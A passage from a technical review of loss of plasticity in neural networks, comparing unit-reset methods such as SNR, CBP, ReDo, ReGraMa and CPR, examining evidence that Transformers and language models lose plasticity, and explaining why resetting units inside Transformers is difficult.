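Farias and Jozefiak tested SNR on four benchmarks. A fully connected network (multilayer perceptron) learned 2,400 permutations of 10,000 MNIST digits and, in a separate test, memorised 100 sets of random labels for 1,200 digits. A convolutional network memorised 50 sets of random labels for 128 CIFAR-10 images and, in another test, learned 500 pairs of classes from Continual ImageNet. The table lists results for plain gradient descent first, then for Adam. Each figure is the average accuracy on the last tenth of the tasks, in per cent, and is the mean of five runs.

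| Method | Permuted MNIST | MNIST, random labels | CIFAR-10, random labels | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No remedy | 71.0 / 64.1 | 11.3 / 11.4 | 18.0 / 15.1 | 78.4 / 58.1 |
| SNR | 85.1 / 88.9 | 97.5 / 98.2 | 98.7 / 97.6 | 88.8 / 84.7 |
| CBP | 84.4 / 87.6 | 95.1 / 94.8 | 96.1 / 33.1 | 84.0 / 81.8 |
| ReDo | 83.1 / 84.6 | 71.6 / 67.1 | 98.1 / 74.4 | 86.9 / 80.3 |
| L2 regularisation | 81.8 / 87.6 | 80.3 / 94.8 | 95.2 / 96.7 | 83.3 / 80.3 |
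| L2 towards the initial weights | 82.9 / 88.3 | 91.3 / 96.1 | 96.6 / 97.6 | 83.2 / 82.7 |
| Shrink and perturb | 82.6 / 87.6 | 92.0 / 95.5 | 97.1 / 97.1 | 85.3 / 81.4 |

SNR came first or tied for first in every column with both optimisers, and no other method came close to that, but many of the margins are small. With Adam, a penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values was never more than 2.1 points behind SNR, and it involves no resets. CBP's 33.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 with Adam is an average of very different runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

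These scores measure how well the networks fit their training data. When Farias and Jozefiak tested networks on 10,000 held-out digits per Permuted MNIST task, SNR's lead disappeared. SNR and the penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values both reached 93.2 per cent, while shrink and perturb reached 93.1 and L2 regularisation 93.0. ReDo reached 90.9 per cent, and a network with no remedy reached 90.0. When the early tasks contained many wrong labels, SNR led again, but by only 0.4 points.

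SNR's clearest practical advantage is that it needs little tuning. On random-label MNIST with plain gradient descent, its accuracy stayed between 97.3 and 97.5 per cent across seven values of $\eta$, from 0.08 down to 0.00125. L2 regularisation scored 12.6, 80.1 and 11.3 per cent at strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. CBP worked well over a wider range than L2 but fell from 92.9 to 11.5 per cent when the replacement rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01. SNR was unstable only on random-label CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent, where its accuracy varied between 81 and 99 per cent with no clear trend.

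However, the sweep was a milder test for SNR than for its competitors, because each step halved $\eta$ but changed the setting for L2 regularisation or CBP tenfold. SNR's waiting time also depends only on the logarithm of $\eta$, so going from 0.08 to 0.00125 makes it just 2.6 times longer. This weak dependence would help someone who has to choose $\eta$ without knowing the future data, since even a bad guess changes SNR's behaviour only moderately.

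### Gradients instead of activity

SNR and ReDo both judge a unit by its output. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that output says little about whether a unit can still learn. Their score, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but replaces the activation with the gradient of the loss with respect to it:

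$$g_i = \frac{\text{mean over inputs of } \left|\partial J/\partial a_i\right|}{\text{mean over inputs and units in the layer of } \left|\partial J/\partial a\right|}$$

ReGraMa periodically resets all units whose gradient-based score is at or below a threshold. Backpropagation already computes the gradients, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

Liu and colleagues give three reasons why activity is a poor guide to what to reset in newer networks. Where several branches merge before the activation function, the output doesn't show what each branch contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero does not mean the unit is dead. Normalisation layers rescale outputs, so the size of an output depends on the rest of the layer.

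In a plain ReLU network, a unit that always outputs zero also passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so the two approaches should largely agree. In a CIFAR-100 experiment with a growing number of classes, ReDo and ReGraMa brought similar improvements. The results differed for BRO-net, an agent with skip connections and layer normalisation that learned to control simulated dogs and humanoids. ReGraMa improved its performance on all four tasks, while ReDo did poorly. In a version of the network twice as deep, ReDo made performance worse. In a simpler agent with tanh or sigmoid units, ReDo sometimes did worse than no resets.

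Part of this argument is circular. Liu and colleagues show that ReDo resets many units with "high learning capacity", but they define learning capacity by the size of the gradient, so any method based on activity would look inaccurate. The agents' performance is better evidence, and so is a test in which removing the units that GraMa had marked as inactive barely affected a BRO-net agent, which suggests those units were contributing little. Most of these comparisons use only four runs.

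A small gradient is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a unit has no influence on the loss or that its output is already about right. A newly reset unit has a gradient score of exactly zero because its outgoing weights start at zero, so ReGraMa would reset it again if it checked immediately. In the BRO-net experiments, ReGraMa checked every 1,000 steps, which gave new units time to learn before the next check, much like CBP's maturity threshold.

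One way to reduce such mistakes is to require both signs of inactivity. ReSiN, a method described in *PRIME* (2026), resets a unit only if its activations and gradients are both close to zero. This would spare a unit with near-zero activations that is still learning, and an active unit that no longer needs to change. The threshold still needs tuning. In the drone-network simulations in *PRIME*, ReSiN's signal matched the paper's own method on changed conditions only after a suitable threshold was found for each environment.

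### Changing a unit only partly

All these scores can be wrong, and a full reset makes each error more harmful. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) argues that many methods restore plasticity by destroying learned information, and that it would be better to prevent the loss of plasticity. A reset can also disturb the rest of the network, because setting a unit's outgoing weights to zero abruptly changes the next layer's inputs. In reinforcement learning, a brief disturbance can make the agent behave badly and collect worse data.

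One response is to keep the unit's old output. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) applies the idea behind plasticity injection to single units. It replaces each faulty unit with three units that receive the same input. One preserves the old knowledge, one is new and is the only one that continues to train, and one cancels the new unit's initial output. The replacement does not immediately change the input to the next layer, but each repair adds two units to store and compute.

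Other methods move the weights only part of the way. UPGD, which Klein and colleagues describe as a soft reset, gives weights with low utility larger gradient steps and more random noise, and leaves those with high utility almost unchanged. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, point out that ReDo, CBP and ReGraMa mix up the question of which units to change with the question of how much to change them. Their method, CPR, periodically updates each unit's incoming and outgoing weights by

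$$w_{\text{in}} \leftarrow (1-r_i)\,w_{\text{in}} + r_i\,\xi, \qquad w_{\text{out}} \leftarrow (1-r_i)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

where $\xi$ is a new random draw and $r_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A full reset is the case $r_i = 1$. If $r_i$ is the same for every unit, the method closely resembles shrink and perturb. CPR instead sets

$$r_i = \rho\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+e^{\kappa(u_i-1)}}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the largest permitted change and $u_i$ is the unit's average gradient relative to its layer. With $\kappa = 16$, the value in all their experiments, every unit at or below the average moves by the full $\rho$. A unit 10 per cent above the average moves by about a third of that, and one 50 per cent above hardly moves at all. So CPR changes far more units at a time than CBP does, but changes each of them less.

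McCutcheon and colleagues ran the slippery-ant task for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million. They counted a collapse whenever an agent's reward fell by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stayed down for four million steps. Only CPR had no collapses in its 15 runs. With a threshold of 4,000, CPR still had none, while plain Adam and every method with full resets collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and ReGraMa had no collapses either, but an agent has to do very well first to fall that far.

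On a sequence of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, CPR ended with a score of 0.200, compared with 0.155 for ReGraMa, 0.137 for ReDo and 0.100 for CBP. The underlying optimiser without resets ended at 0.145, higher than both ReDo and CBP, although CBP had raised the average score over the whole run. On a sequence of simplified Atari games, CPR ended with 52.3 and the next best method with 15.0. Each method had only five runs per sequence, and CPR's scores on the games varied widely.

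Most comparisons between reset methods change several choices at once. SNR differs from CBP in both its score and its rule, so its better results could be mostly due to either. CPR and ReGraMa are more comparable because both use gradients, but they still differ in how many units they change. *PRIME* reports a more controlled test, in which the same detector triggered either full resets or ReSiN's milder perturbations, equally often. The two performed about equally well, so in that setting, softening the reset brought no clear benefit when the choice of units and the timing were the same.

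## Do Transformers and language models lose plasticity?

Most of the networks described so far were fully connected or convolutional, and the few Transformers among them were small. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou tested a single Transformer block on made-up ciphers, with a new cipher for each task. The model had to replace each letter in a string with one that depended on that letter and the letter before it. When the cipher changed abruptly, the model's score on unseen strings fell to 20 per cent after 50 tasks. Farias and Jozefiak saw severe loss of plasticity in a GPT-style model with fewer than a million parameters, also on synthetic text. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) describes the problem in image Transformers.

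These results may not carry over to real language. A new cipher invalidates nearly everything the model has learned, whereas a model that moves from French to Spanish can reuse much of it. Cho and colleagues had tested language models with more than a billion parameters, but on only eight tasks, and small networks often decline only after far more. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, published a much longer test on natural text.

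### Eight languages in rotation

The Zyphra team trained eight GPT-style models with between 5 and 314 million parameters. These counts exclude the table that gives each token its vector, and in the smallest model that table has ten times as many weights as all the layers combined. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English. Each stretch of 5 billion tokens is a task, so a cycle of eight tasks has 40 billion tokens. The learning rate was constant except for a short warm-up at the start of each task.

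The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens. The team had set aside 100 billion tokens per language, so any run longer than 20 cycles must have reused some text.

At the end of each cycle, the researchers gave a copy of the model a probing task of 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They measured its loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means faster learning. They then compared the area after cycle $k$, $A_k$, with the area after the first cycle:

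$$100 \times \left(\frac{A_k}{A_1} - 1\right)$$

A positive value means the model learns Vietnamese less well than it did after one cycle. It may still learn Vietnamese better than a fresh network would, because it has already learned eight other languages.

Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline straight after the first cycle. Larger models improved at first, because training on the other languages helped them with Vietnamese. Before the trend reversed, the area shrank by 0.5 per cent for the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5 per cent for the largest.

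These effects are small. In a separate comparison, the team trained the three smallest models on just one of the eight languages and then on Vietnamese. English was the best preparation for all three, and the choice of language changed the area by 1.7 to 2 per cent, about as much as the entire improvement in the largest model.

Differences of this size could easily hide a loss of plasticity, so the researchers always probed after Russian in the main test. To pinpoint when the loss began, they added probes after Chinese and German, which prepare a model about as well as Russian does. They smoothed each curve by averaging three neighbouring probes and took its lowest point as the onset. The table shows these onsets next to the values from a formula they fitted to them.

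| Parameters (millions) | Onset (task) | Tokens by then (billions) | Onset from the formula (task) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 138 |

The decline may start long before it becomes visible, because what a model learned from earlier tasks can help it with later ones and hide the loss. Larger models gained more from the other languages, so their damage may have built up at least as fast but taken longer to show.

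The larger models also had lower learning rates, because the team tuned the rate to model size, using 0.003 for the smallest and 0.001 for the largest. A lower rate usually changes the weights more slowly, which could by itself delay the onset of plasticity loss.

### How far does size help?

The formula is a power law, in which $P$ is the number of parameters outside the token table and $T$ is the task at which the decline becomes visible:

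$$T = 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269}$$

For a model with one billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 27.7 million, so $T$ is about 360 tasks. At 5 billion tokens per task, that is 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with seven billion parameters, plasticity loss begins about five times later ($7^{0.8269} \approx 5$), after roughly 9 trillion tokens. Because the exponent is below 1, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing model size brings diminishing returns and cannot prevent plasticity loss on its own.

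The power law fits the eight models fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.897. A straight line fits almost as well, at 0.891, but is less accurate on models left out of the fit, with a typical error of 31 tasks compared with 18 for the power law. Even 18 tasks is a large error, because half the onsets come at task 18 or earlier. For the model with 53 million parameters, the power law predicts onset at task 32, but it came at task 54.

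The exponent is also uncertain, which weakens the evidence for diminishing returns. With a standard error of 0.103 and only eight models, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. The data are therefore compatible with an exponent of 1, which would make the onset proportional to size.

The uncertainty grows quickly beyond the tested sizes. A model with one billion parameters is about three times the size of the largest in the study, and one with seven billion is 22 times its size. If the power law holds that far, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a single new model runs from about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens at one billion parameters, and from about 2 to 44 trillion at seven billion. These intervals don't account for the possibility that the pattern changes in larger models.

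The broad finding that larger models lose plasticity later is better supported, because it also appears in other kinds of network. In a 2023 study, Lyle and colleagues enlarged networks trained on simple image problems until the networks no longer fitted on a single graphics processor. Plasticity loss shrank steadily but never disappeared.

### Training on an unchanging mixture

Sudden changes of language might have caused the decline, so the Zyphra team also trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together. They ran the Vietnamese probe after every 5 billion tokens. All three models eventually got worse at it, and the larger ones again took longer to decline.

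The model with 27 million parameters returned to its starting level after 475 billion tokens on the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. We can't tell from this difference how much extra harm the switches did, because the first probe, which set the starting level, came after 5 billion tokens on the mixture and after 40 billion in the rotation. A model that has seen only 5 billion tokens has probably had less help from other languages, so it has more room to improve before it falls back to where it started.

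Liu and Mou, by contrast, found that networks largely kept their plasticity when tasks changed gradually. Both results could be right if abrupt changes cause plasticity to fall quickly and long training causes it to fall slowly. The Zyphra models trained for far longer than Liu and Mou's. The models on the mixture also had an extreme amount of data for their size. The 27-million-parameter model had trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter by the time it was back at its starting level.

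### What changed inside the models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several of the suspected causes of plasticity loss while the languages rotated, focusing on the models with 12, 53 and 106 million parameters. None of these measurements reliably tracked the models' ability to learn Vietnamese.

The average size of the weights usually grew, but this growth did not always coincide with worsening performance. In the 53-million model, it rose over the first seven cycles while the model was still getting better at Vietnamese. In the 106-million model, it fell steadily from the eighth cycle to the twentieth while the model was getting worse. All the models used a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting. However, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger decay can make a language model more plastic.

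Dormant units accumulated in the MLP blocks of the two larger models, mostly in a single layer. With a dormancy threshold of 1 per cent of the layer's average activation, more than 95 per cent of units became dormant in the eighth of nine layers in the 53-million model, and nearly 80 per cent in the tenth of eleven layers in the 106-million model. In the 12-million model, however, the share of dormant units stopped growing after the fifth cycle, even though it lost the most plasticity of the three and kept getting worse.

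A layer with such a high share of dormant units can still be active. If 95 per cent of the units are below 1 per cent of the layer's average activity, the remaining 5 per cent must be about 20 times as active as the average, so a few very active units could make the rest count as dormant. GELU units also rarely output exactly zero, so a dormant unit can still contribute a little.

The attention heads sometimes changed as well. A head gives each earlier token a share $p_i$ of its attention, and the entropy of these shares measures how widely the attention is spread:

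$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A head's entropy is 0 if it attends to a single token, and $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, if it spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens. The researchers called a head "collapsed" if its average entropy was below 10 per cent of the maximum, and "lazy" if it was above 90 per cent. A lazy head mostly averages over all the tokens, so it can pass on little information specific to the current one.

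As training went on, the share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million model but fell in the 106-million one. Lazy heads became more common before the onset in the 106-million model, but only afterward in the 12-million model. Sometimes a whole layer changed. For example, the ninth layer of the 53-million model collapsed for several cycles and then recovered.

The researchers suspect that larger weights, dormant units and faulty attention heads each reduce a model's ability to learn, but they write that they have not found conclusive evidence. They only observed these changes and did not reverse any of them to see whether learning improved.

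### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in larger models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Developers normally pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer and colleagues asked whether more pretraining always improves the fine-tuned model.

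They used OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters and publicly released copies from many points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants, using the best learning rate for each copy. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the copy with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 per cent lower at following instructions than the copy with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its results were back at the level of a copy with 1.5 trillion tokens.

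Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". In OLMo-1B, it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. When they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, some of its general abilities declined with longer pretraining, but its score on the image task did not. They saw no overtraining in seven-billion-parameter models, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

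The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later copies had seen more data but also had a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each model had its own run, which ended with the learning rate at zero.

They then added random noise to the finished models' weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond a certain point the noisy models got worse with more pretraining. That point came sooner with more noise.

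A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analyse a network made of two matrices of size $d \times d$, with no activation function, which learns the features of its task one after another, strongest first. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of feature $n$ and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise. Learning the feature removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$, but it also makes both matrices larger in that direction, so the noise in each one now has more to act on. This adds an expected error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The expected loss after adding noise therefore changes by

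$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Since the noisy network learns weak features last, longer training eventually makes it worse.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, as random noise does, though its changes are not random. The researchers fine-tuned their 30-million-parameter models on six datasets, choosing the best learning rate each time. Models with very long pretraining ended up worse at predicting general web text on four of the datasets, and worse at the new task itself on two.

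### Is overtraining a loss of plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as loss of plasticity and say it fits their formula. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues saw the problem beyond 2.5 trillion. For seven billion parameters, it puts the onset at 9 trillion, so a test that stopped at 3 trillion should not find the problem. But the prediction intervals are so wide that a much poorer match would also have counted as agreement.

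A larger model with much longer pretraining would be a good test. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts onset at about 10 trillion for a model of that size.

Most of what Springer and colleagues measured as overtraining is forgetting. The lower scores on science questions and worse predictions of web text show that fine-tuning destroyed abilities the model already had. OLMo-1B's lower instruction-following score and the small models' results on two of the six datasets are evidence that the models also learned the new task less well, but OLMo-1B's image score did not fall.

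Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found that later checkpoints of several language models forget more during fine-tuning. They attribute this more to the falling learning rate than to the number of training tokens. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ cannot settle where the loss has a curvature above $2/\alpha$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. Reducing the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit from 200 to 2,000. A lower learning rate therefore lets the model move into sharper regions, where small changes to the weights have larger effects. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so the limit may not apply to them exactly.

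Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, trained at a constant learning rate for a long time before the rate dropped. The researchers estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose rapidly once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

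Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more inclined both to learn new features and to forget old ones, which would make overtraining almost the opposite of lost plasticity. However, they judged learning by the loss on the fine-tuning data, which doesn't show how well the models handle new examples. They also acknowledge that their evidence for the role of the learning rate is correlational.

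A falling learning rate may not explain all of these results. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, yet the models with more pretraining were still more sensitive, although they had also spent more steps at low learning rates. A falling learning rate cannot explain the Zyphra results, because those models trained at a constant rate between warm-ups.

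How fine-tuning begins also matters. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss instead of switching at once, which reduced the damage from overtraining. On one instruction dataset, Tulu, their best result came from the copy with the longest pretraining. That copy could still learn the new task well, so its poor results after an abrupt switch would understate its plasticity.

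The closest 2026 evidence of slower learning in pretrained models is in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, by Ren, Deng and colleagues. They continued training several language models, with roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on about 100 million tokens of PubMed medical research. They then fine-tuned copies saved at different points in this training on maths problems, Python programming and general questions. The later copies learned all three more slowly, but were no slower to learn from more PubMed text.

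Ren and colleagues trace part of the problem to the output layer, whose weights $W$ turn the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Let $g$ be the error in the prediction, which is 1 minus the predicted probability for the correct token and minus the predicted probability for every other token. The rest of the network receives this error only after it has passed back through the output layer, as $W^\top g$. The researchers therefore measure

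$$R = \text{average of } \frac{\|W^\top g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

for the examples of a given task. A smaller $R$ means that less of the error signal reaches the earlier layers. During the PubMed training, $R$ fell for the three other tasks but showed no steady decline for PubMed. When the researchers put the original output layer back before fine-tuning, the models recovered some of their learning speed. The recovery was usually larger where $R$ had fallen further, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

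This effect appeared after about 1/300 as many tokens as the earliest onset in the Zyphra study, so it may be a different problem. Some of it may also be forgetting, because Ren and colleagues compared the area under the loss curve with that of the original model, which already knew some maths and programming. A model that has forgotten these subjects starts with a higher loss, which increases the area even if it learns just as fast. Putting back the original output layer could also restore some of the forgotten knowledge. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the three tasks in sequence without the PubMed training, the loss of plasticity was weak.

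### Transformers with a memory of recent examples

One set of experiments found no loss of plasticity in Transformers. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, gave small Transformers a memory of the last 100 training examples. Experience replay usually means training on stored examples again. Here, the Transformer received them as part of its input, next to the new example $x$ whose answer it had to predict:

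$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_{100} & x \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_{100} & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first 100 columns each contain an old input and its correct answer. The last column contains the new input, with a zero in place of the answer.

The researchers compared this Transformer with a fully connected network on three problems. The first was a version of Slowly-Changing Regression with 1,000 tasks. The second was Permuted MNIST with 7,000 tasks, with the pictures shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels to save computation. The third had 5,000 tasks, in which the networks had to estimate future rewards in random chains of ten states. The fully connected network got worse on all three problems, while the Transformer kept improving. On Permuted MNIST, the Transformer eventually became more accurate than the fully connected network, even though it had about 70,000 parameters and the other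 network had about 8 million.

On the regression and reward problems, Wang and colleagues gave the same 100 examples to a fully connected network and to a recurrent network, which reads its input one column at a time. Neither showed clear signs of learning, so memory alone was not enough. The researchers conjecture that the Transformer succeeded through in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the input without changing any weights. A Transformer that has learned a general method for using the 100 examples could handle a new task as soon as its memory contained examples from that task. The researchers stress that they have no decisive evidence for this explanation.

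If the conjecture is right, the experiments are weak evidence about whether the weights can still learn. The tasks all come from the same distribution, so the weights are always trained on the same problem, predicting an answer from 100 recent examples. A test of plasticity would need a change that the memory could not handle. The researchers also didn't test a Transformer without the memory, so their results don't show whether the architecture helps by itself.

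The networks were also very different from a language model, as they had only attention layers. They lacked layer normalisation and the MLP blocks in which the Zyphra team found dormant units. Longer memories would also require a lot of computation, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length. Ordinary language models can also learn in context, but this did not prevent the decline of the Zyphra models, which processed 2,048 tokens at a time.

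## Why is it hard to reset units inside a Transformer?

In two of the Zyphra language models, dormant units accumulated in the MLP blocks. CBP and ReDo reset such units, but several features of Transformers, and of the way developers train them, make these methods hard to apply. Researchers have measured some of these obstacles, while others follow from the architecture and nobody has tested them separately.

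### Attention has no separate units

CBP can replace a unit because the unit has its own incoming weights, non-linearity and outgoing weights. The hidden units of an MLP block fit this description, but the coordinates inside an attention head do not. A head compares two tokens by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

$$q \cdot k = q_1k_1 + q_2k_2 + \dots$$

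A query coordinate affects the attention score only through its product with the matching key coordinate. If $q_1$ is always large but $k_1$ is always zero, their product adds nothing to the score, so the size of $q_1$ alone doesn't show how useful it is.

Scoring the products only partly helps. Suppose a head has two dimensions, all its queries are multiples of (2, 0), and all its keys are multiples of (3, 0). The query (2, 0) and the key (3, 0) give a score of 6, and the second coordinate is unused. If the query and key weights change so that every query and key rotates by 45 degrees, these two vectors become about (1.41, 1.41) and (2.12, 2.12), and their score is still $3 + 3 = 6$. The head computes the same thing as before and still has one unused dimension, but each coordinate now contributes half of the score, so neither looks unused.

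Value vectors can also be rotated without changing the result, provided the head's output weights are rotated to match, because only a weighted average is applied between the value weights and the output weights. In an MLP block, however, the non-linearity acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the hidden values would change the result. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) gives this as the reason why MLP units are more likely than coordinates of the residual stream to represent something meaningful.

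A residual-stream coordinate is even harder to reset, because every layer reads it and writes to it. The image Transformer that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used in 2025 has eight layers, a stream of 384 coordinates and 1,536 hidden units per MLP block. Each hidden unit has 384 incoming and 384 outgoing weights, not counting its bias. A stream coordinate touches 4,608 weights in each layer, or 36,864 across all eight, which is 48 times as many as a hidden unit. Redrawing all of these weights would disturb the whole network.

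These arguments are based on the Transformer's structure, but the problems they describe have already limited what researchers can try. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues applied CBP and ReDo only to the MLP blocks because nobody had proposed a version for attention. This left both methods unable to reset about a third of the model's weights, including query and key weights deep in the network that shrank exponentially during training.

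The limitation would matter less if most of the damage were in the MLP blocks, and some evidence suggests that it is. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* tracked a standard image Transformer through 200 tasks of five classes each. At every depth, the MLP blocks had a lower effective rank than the attention blocks, and their weights grew faster. Attention was fairly stable in the early layers but became unstable in the deeper ones, where the value weights changed most erratically.

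A version of CBP for attention also seems possible. It could rank query-key pairs by their average product, draw new query weights for the weakest pair and set the matching key weights to zero. The new pair would add nothing to the attention score at first, much like a new unit in CBP. This method would still fail to detect the wasted dimension in the rotated head.

Selective weight reinitialisation (SWR) resets individual weights, so it works for any weight matrix and doesn't need a definition of a unit. Its most successful version scores each weight $w$ by $|w \cdot \partial J/\partial w|$, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero, and gives the lowest-scoring weights new random values. But a low score means only that setting the weight to zero would do little harm. The new value is not zero, so it changes the network's output immediately. CBP sets a reset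 unit's outgoing weights to zero to prevent this.

### Layer normalisation ties units together

Setting a reset unit's outgoing weights to zero gives less protection when layer normalisation is applied before those weights. Suppose a layer has four units with outputs (3, 1, 0, 0). Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.22, so the first unit's normalised value is $(3-1)/1.22 = 1.63$. CBP resets the last unit, and its output becomes 4. The mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 1.58, so the first unit's normalised value falls to $(3-2)/1.58 = 0.63$. The reset unit adds nothing to the next layer's input because its outgoing weights are zero, but the first unit's signal to that layer is now much weaker, even though its own weights have not changed.

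This happens because the squares of the normalised values, before the learned scales and shifts, always add up to the number of units, which is 4 in both cases here. If one unit's square grows, the total of the others must shrink. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this fixed sum geometrically: a normaliser's outputs always lie on an ellipsoid.

The effect of a single unit is much weaker in a wide layer. In a layer of 1,000 units whose outputs have a mean and standard deviation of 1, if one silent unit starts firing at 4, the normalised value of a unit with an output of 3 falls by only about 0.6 per cent. If 50 silent units start firing at 4 together, it falls by 23 per cent. Resetting units one at a time, as CBP does, is therefore safer here than resetting them in batches, as ReDo does.

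Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that unit resets work less well in fully connected networks with layer normalisation. These networks applied the normalisation after the activation function, as in the example. They did not test whether the shared budget caused the result, but it is a plausible explanation.

Most language models instead normalise before each block, an arrangement called pre-norm. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) names GPT and LLaMA among the leading models that do this. In an MLP block, a hidden unit's output is therefore multiplied by $W_{\text{out}}$ before it reaches any normaliser. If the unit's outgoing weights are zero, it adds nothing to the stream, and no other unit in the model changes. So the numerical example doesn't apply to these units at the moment of a reset.

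Resetting a unit still has an indirect effect, because later normalisers rescale the whole stream when the old unit's contribution is removed and as the new unit's outgoing weights grow. But they respond to every ordinary training step in the same way, and the changes should be small if the old unit really had low utility.

Normalisation can also mislead the utility score, much as softmax does in a classifier's last hidden layer. If a unit's outgoing weights are all equal, every later layer normalisation removes its contribution by subtracting the mean, but CBP may still give it a high score. Subtracting the average outgoing weight before adding up the sizes would correct this. (Some newer models use a normaliser that doesn't subtract the mean, and there the addition does have an effect.)

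### Units that are quiet but not dead

With ReLU, a unit that outputs zero on every input gets no gradient, so there is a clear reason to reset it. The reason is less clear with GELU. At a pre-activation of $z = -3$, GELU's output is about −0.004 and its slope is about −0.012, so the unit contributes almost nothing but still gets a small gradient. Adam can turn that gradient into a step of normal size, so the unit may recover without a reset.

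Most current language models also use gated MLP blocks. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used kind is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and its output is

$$a_i = (w_{\text{up},i} \cdot x)\;\times\;\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the normalised vector and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is another smooth relative of ReLU. The output can be small because the gate is nearly closed or because the other factor is close to zero. In the first case the up weights get almost no gradient, and in the second the gate weights get almost none. A score based on the output alone cannot tell these cases apart.

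CBP's reset is easier to extend to gated units than its scoring is. The reset can draw both sets of incoming weights at random and set the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't affect the block's output. The two incoming sets should not both be zero, because each factor in the unit's product would then be zero and the other would receive no gradient.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much near-zero activations matter in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They kept only the largest activations, enough to make up a chosen fraction of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the fraction is 0.8, only the 5 and the 3 are kept. They then looked for the largest share of activations they could set to zero while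 the model kept at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy.

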